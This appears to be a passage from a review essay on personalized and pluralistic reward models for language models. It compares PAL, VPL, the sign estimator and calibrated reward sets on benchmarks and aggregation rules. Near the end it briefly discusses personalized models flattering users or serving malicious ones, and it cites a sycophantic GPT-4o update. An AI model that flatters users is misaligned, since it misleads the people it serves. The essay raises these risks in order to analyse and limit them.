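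### Independent tests of PAL

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested PAL on real users' choices. Their benchmark draws on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five AI judges tended to disagree.

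PAL correctly predicted 60.56% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 56.81% on PRISM when built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 56.69% and 54.23%. Guessing would give 50%. The margin of error on Chatbot Arena is almost six points, so the ranking of methods on that dataset is unreliable. The margin on PRISM is under two points. VPL, another method that learns a description of each user from their choices, scored about 58% on PRISM with either model.

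So PAL does better than chance on real users, but far below the 90% it reached on artificial ones. The benchmark is deliberately hard and gives PAL little data on each user. The median Chatbot Arena user had made only seven comparisons, and some of those had to be kept for testing.

PAL did worse on *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. A reward model then had to pick the answer that followed the list without seeing the list itself. Gemini 3 Flash also got the best score in any subject area, 75.94%. When it could see the list, it scored at least 97.78%.

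With the 8-billion-parameter model, PAL scored between 48.76% and 51.49% across the three subject areas, no better than guessing, while an ordinary BTL reward model scored between 57.53% and 60.89%. PAL also scored lower than the BTL model in every comparison with the 3-billion-parameter model, and it did so whether or not Ma and colleagues added a summary of the user's history.

However, Ma and colleagues had to remove the part of PAL that learns from a newcomer's choices, because each user had asked only one question and there were no earlier comparisons to fit the weights to. They instead trained a network to predict the weights from the user's five most recent posts. The users had not chosen between the two answers either, so the benchmark tests whether a model can infer a person's needs from what they have written. PAL's failure is a reason not to expect its prototypes to work without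 comparisons from the user, but it is weak evidence against the ten-answer procedure that Chen and colleagues proposed.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better responses, using six ordinary reward models. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark, yet it came second when each model picked the best of 16 responses, and second again when used for reinforcement learning. So even if PAL were clearly more accurate on real answers, researchers would still need to test whether users receive responses they like better.

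## Personalize, aggregate or present several views

No one replacement for the single reward model works in every case. Personal rewards suit answers that affect only the person who asked. When many people share an answer or a rule, somebody has to decide how to weigh their preferences against one another. PAL can inform that decision, but somebody would still have to make it even if the developer knew everyone's preferences exactly.

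### Three kinds of pluralism

In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. It would set out the cases for expanding the car-free area broadly, for expanding it with exemptions and for keeping access as it is. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable.
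- A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. Asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would explain what that priority implies.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% among the three positions, so would the model's answers over many conversations.

Presenting every reasonable answer requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and it can make a weak view look as well supported as the rest. Steering a model by group labels can produce stereotypes. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions if they are common.

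Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment reduces distributional pluralism. They gave models multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality before and after alignment, and compared the answers with people's. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions, was larger after alignment in 23 of 24 comparisons. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. But two of the aligned models, Alpaca and Tulu, were fine-tuned on example answers without RLHF, so we can't conclude from these tests that the single reward model caused the loss of pluralism.

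Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret such losses differently. On open-ended questions, they found that alignment removes unhelpful content and produces longer answers, each covering what several of the original model's answers would have said. Much of the apparent loss is therefore a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. The two findings are compatible, since the answer to a multiple-choice question can't cover several views. However, combining the original model's answers preserves only the views it already expressed, which may not be the views people hold.

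PAL supports steerable pluralism, using a person's past choices in place of a stated perspective. Predicting individuals accurately doesn't make a model pluralistic in the other two senses. A developer could move towards distributional pluralism by sampling users at random from the population and answering according to each user's reward, but Chen and colleagues test only how well PAL predicts choices.

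Chen and colleagues cite the roadmap on the need to capture plural values, but call its methods top-down. That criticism is fair for benchmarks that score named objectives and for steering towards attributes that a designer lists, but not for the roadmap's idea of a jury, in which each member could have their own reward model and a chosen formula would combine the scores. Sorensen and colleagues warn that estimating each juror's preferences may take a lot of data. PAL is a way to reduce that need, so it is closer to the jury proposal than the criticism suggests.

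### The case for one policy

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer who doesn't know what type of user is asking needs a single policy. A single policy may also be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than taste. Their objective for this policy is the average reward across user types, weighted by how common each type is.

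Shirali and colleagues prefer to average people's rewards because comparisons reveal only the gaps between each person's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's answers. It also raises every output's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But it can change who counts as worst off, and so which output is best for the worst-off person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. They see little reason to weight people unequally in most cases.

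Averaging still requires comparing the size of one person's gaps with another's. In the BTL model, more consistent choices imply larger gaps, so a person who always picks the same output appears to care a great deal, even if the choice is trivial to them. According to *MixDPO* (2026), preference datasets don't directly record how strong a preference is.

Ordinary training doesn't maximize the average anyway. When preferences vary, DPO ranks outputs by Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers an output to a random alternative from the dataset. Standard reward models do much the same. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people. The first four columns of numbers show their rewards and the average, and the last shows how often each length would win against another:

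| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Ordinary training ranks medium summaries first, although nobody strongly favours them and their average reward is the lowest. A person chooses the summary they prefer 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1 and 98% of the time when it is higher by 4, so a strong preference adds little to the count of choices.

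Averaging scores doesn't always avoid such compromises. PAL-A scores an output by its squared distance from a person's ideal point, so the output with the best average score is the one nearest the average of everyone's ideal points. If seven people have ideal points at 0.9 and three at 0.2, the best summary by this measure is at 0.69, which is nobody's ideal.

Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Shirali and colleagues found that a different mix of alternatives would change the ranking of the answers for 306 of 1,519 Pew survey questions, and the top answer for 136.

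They also prove that nobody can learn the average-reward ranking from anonymous comparisons without further assumptions. One practical solution is to learn a reward for each type of user, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons using that average and train one policy on the relabelled data. PAL could supply the personal rewards, so its methods may be useful even to a developer who wants one model for everyone.

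In a talk at Vinayak's university, *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, Farias (2026) proposed a remedy that works with anonymous answers. Standard training fits a reward to how often people choose each output. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias explain in *The Sign Estimator* (2025) that this gives people who waver more influence than people who choose consistently. Their method picks a reward whose ranking agrees with as many answers as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps between rewards. If people's rewards lie symmetrically around the average, the majority's choice in each pair is also the output with the higher average reward, so the method recovers the right ranking.

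In a test with 200 simulated personas, the sign estimator cut disagreement with the true average ranking from 12% to 8%, although the personas didn't meet the symmetry condition. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real feedback, where the method predicted preferences better than standard training and several methods that model groups of users.

Symmetry fails in the case that matters most to minorities. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Standard training picks the majority's option however strongly the minority feels, and so does the sign estimator, because it follows the majority in each pair. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues propose recovering the average preference by recording how long people take to answer, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

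### Answers and rules that people share

A city can't give each resident a different rule about car-free streets. With a perfect reward model for each resident, the city would know how much everyone gains or loses under each rule, but not how much one resident's loss should count against another's gain. The same problem arises with a published answer that everybody reads, or a moderation rule for a shared forum.

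Even a private conversation can affect other people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes, which affect patients who never use the model. A reward that PAL learns from the doctor's choices may favour brief notes that leave out something the patient would want on record.

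### Between one reward and one for each person

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the rewards that favour one output equals the share of annotators who favour it. For the ten people in the summary example, a reward for long summaries with weight 0.7 and one for short summaries with weight 0.3 would be calibrated. The developer trains a policy on each reward and can then show users every policy's answer, match each user with a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

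The number of rewards needed depends on how precise the calibration must be, not on the size of the population. Sets of two to four rewards matched the annotators' votes on four datasets better than any single reward that only predicts the majority's choice. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary BTL model can express a 70% to 30% split with one reward. The more important benefit is that each reward can represent a different view for a policy to follow.

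Halpern and colleagues need to know how several people voted on each pair, but not who those people were, so the rewards may not correspond to real people. In the summary example, ten people who all waver would get the same set of rewards as the group that splits seven to three.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a related limit. If each user provides a finite amount of data, binary comparisons can't identify the hidden preferences in a population, even with infinitely many users, but rankings of three or more responses can.

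This failure only partly applies to PAL. The 2024 preprint of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* describes it for users who make one comparison each. PAL would struggle there too, because knowing who gave an answer helps little if that person gives only one. If each person gives two answers, the two groups of ten look different. In the group that splits seven to three, 70% choose the long summary both times, compared with about 49% in the group whose members waver. PAL also models each person's preferences as a mixture of a fixed number of prototypes, which leaves fewer possibilities to tell apart, and it can predict choices well without recovering the true types.

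Forced choices create another ambiguity, which does affect PAL. People with no preference between two outputs still have to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether apparent disagreement comes from these forced picks, from lasting differences between people, or from both. Letting annotators answer "no preference" would help separate the two causes.

Chidambaram and colleagues first train a policy for each type they find, then combine these into one policy by min-max regret. A group's regret is how much less reward it gets from the shared policy than it would from its own best policy. The method chooses the shared policy that makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, so this standard avoids the problem that Shirali and colleagues identify with helping whichever group has the lowest reward.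 It still requires comparing the size of regret across groups.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), who introduced VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, warn that a reward model can ignore a minority when the majority weakly prefers something that severely harms that minority. Haytham ElFadeel recounts an example in which a chatbot advises college applicants. Wealthy annotators care little about financial aid information, while low-income annotators badly need it, and standard RLHF learns to give it low priority.

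Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants are wealthy and gain 1 point if the chatbot opens with campus life instead of financial aid. The other 20 gain 3 points if it opens with aid. With these invented numbers, the options compare as follows:

| Opening | Average gain | Largest regret | Applicants who get their preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus life for everyone | 0.8 | 3 | 80% |
| Financial aid for everyone | 0.6 | 1 | 20% |
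| Whichever each applicant prefers | 1.4 | 0 | 100% |

If everyone must get the same opening, campus life gives the highest average welfare, but aid minimizes the maximum regret. If aid were worth 10 points to the poorer applicants, its average gain would rise to 2 and it would be the better choice by both standards. An ordinary reward model would still rank campus life first, because under the BTL formula applicants would choose it in about 58% of comparisons.

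Neither standard is right for every case. Min-max regret protects small groups but ignores their size, so it would choose aid even if only one applicant in 100 needed it. Average welfare accounts for group size, but it can leave a small group badly off to benefit many people slightly. Shirali and colleagues favour the average, but accept that the choice is social and political and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

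Personal rewards do best by all three measures, provided the chatbot knows who needs aid. Before a newcomer has answered any questions, PAL can only use something like the average of earlier users, which here means campus life. VPL raised accuracy from 47% to 76% in tests with simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, but *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that it can revert to a single reward when data are sparse. The people who have answered the fewest questions may therefore get the majority's reward.

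Chen and colleagues judge PAL by how accurately it predicts people's choices. This measure gives a wrong prediction about financial aid the same weight as one about tone. To learn whether PAL is also fairer, researchers would have to report its errors for each group and estimate how much those errors harm people.

Vinayak also co-wrote CuRe (2025), a benchmark of cultural gaps in what image generators depict. It doesn't test reward models, so it is not evidence for or against PAL.

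### Risks of personal rewards, and shared limits

Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalized model could flatter users or align with malicious ones. Halpern and colleagues warn of echo chambers, in which people hear only views like their own, and offer their small set of rewards as a safeguard. Neither paper measures how often these harms occur. The closest real case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which did not involve personal rewards.

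The risk of isolation depends on which preferences the reward model learns. Personalizing the length of summaries hides nothing important from a user, but a reward model that learns their politics may rank the answer they already agree with first, which works against Overton pluralism.

Privacy is a more definite problem. PAL must link each person's answers during training and then keep that person's weights. The weights are only a few numbers, but they could reveal political or religious leanings if the prototypes differ along those lines. The sign estimator and the method of Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't need to know who gave which answer.

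Some users will also want a model without safeguards. PAL happens to offer a little protection because it can only represent preferences that are mixtures of its prototypes. That protection disappears if enough people in the training data want the same thing and a prototype forms around their preferences.

The best reply to these objections is to set limits that apply to everyone and personalize within them. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer within an acceptable range, and Poddar and colleagues suggest that a designer could list topics on which the model should not personalize. A developer could discard any output that breaks a shared rule, then rank the rest by the user's own reward. This is safer than adding a safety score to the personal reward, because a large enough personal reward could outweigh the safety score.

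Such a filter works well against dangerous instructions but poorly against flattery, because each flattering answer may be acceptable on its own. To limit flattery, it would be better to restrict what the personal reward can learn, for instance by fitting it only to pairs of answers that make the same points in different styles. For contested political questions, the model could present several views to everyone.

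Shared limits raise the aggregation problem again, because people also disagree about where to set them. Ali and colleagues found that men and women differed in how toxic they considered the same kinds of responses. A developer who filters out toxic answers before personalizing the rest has chosen whose judgment of toxicity to use.
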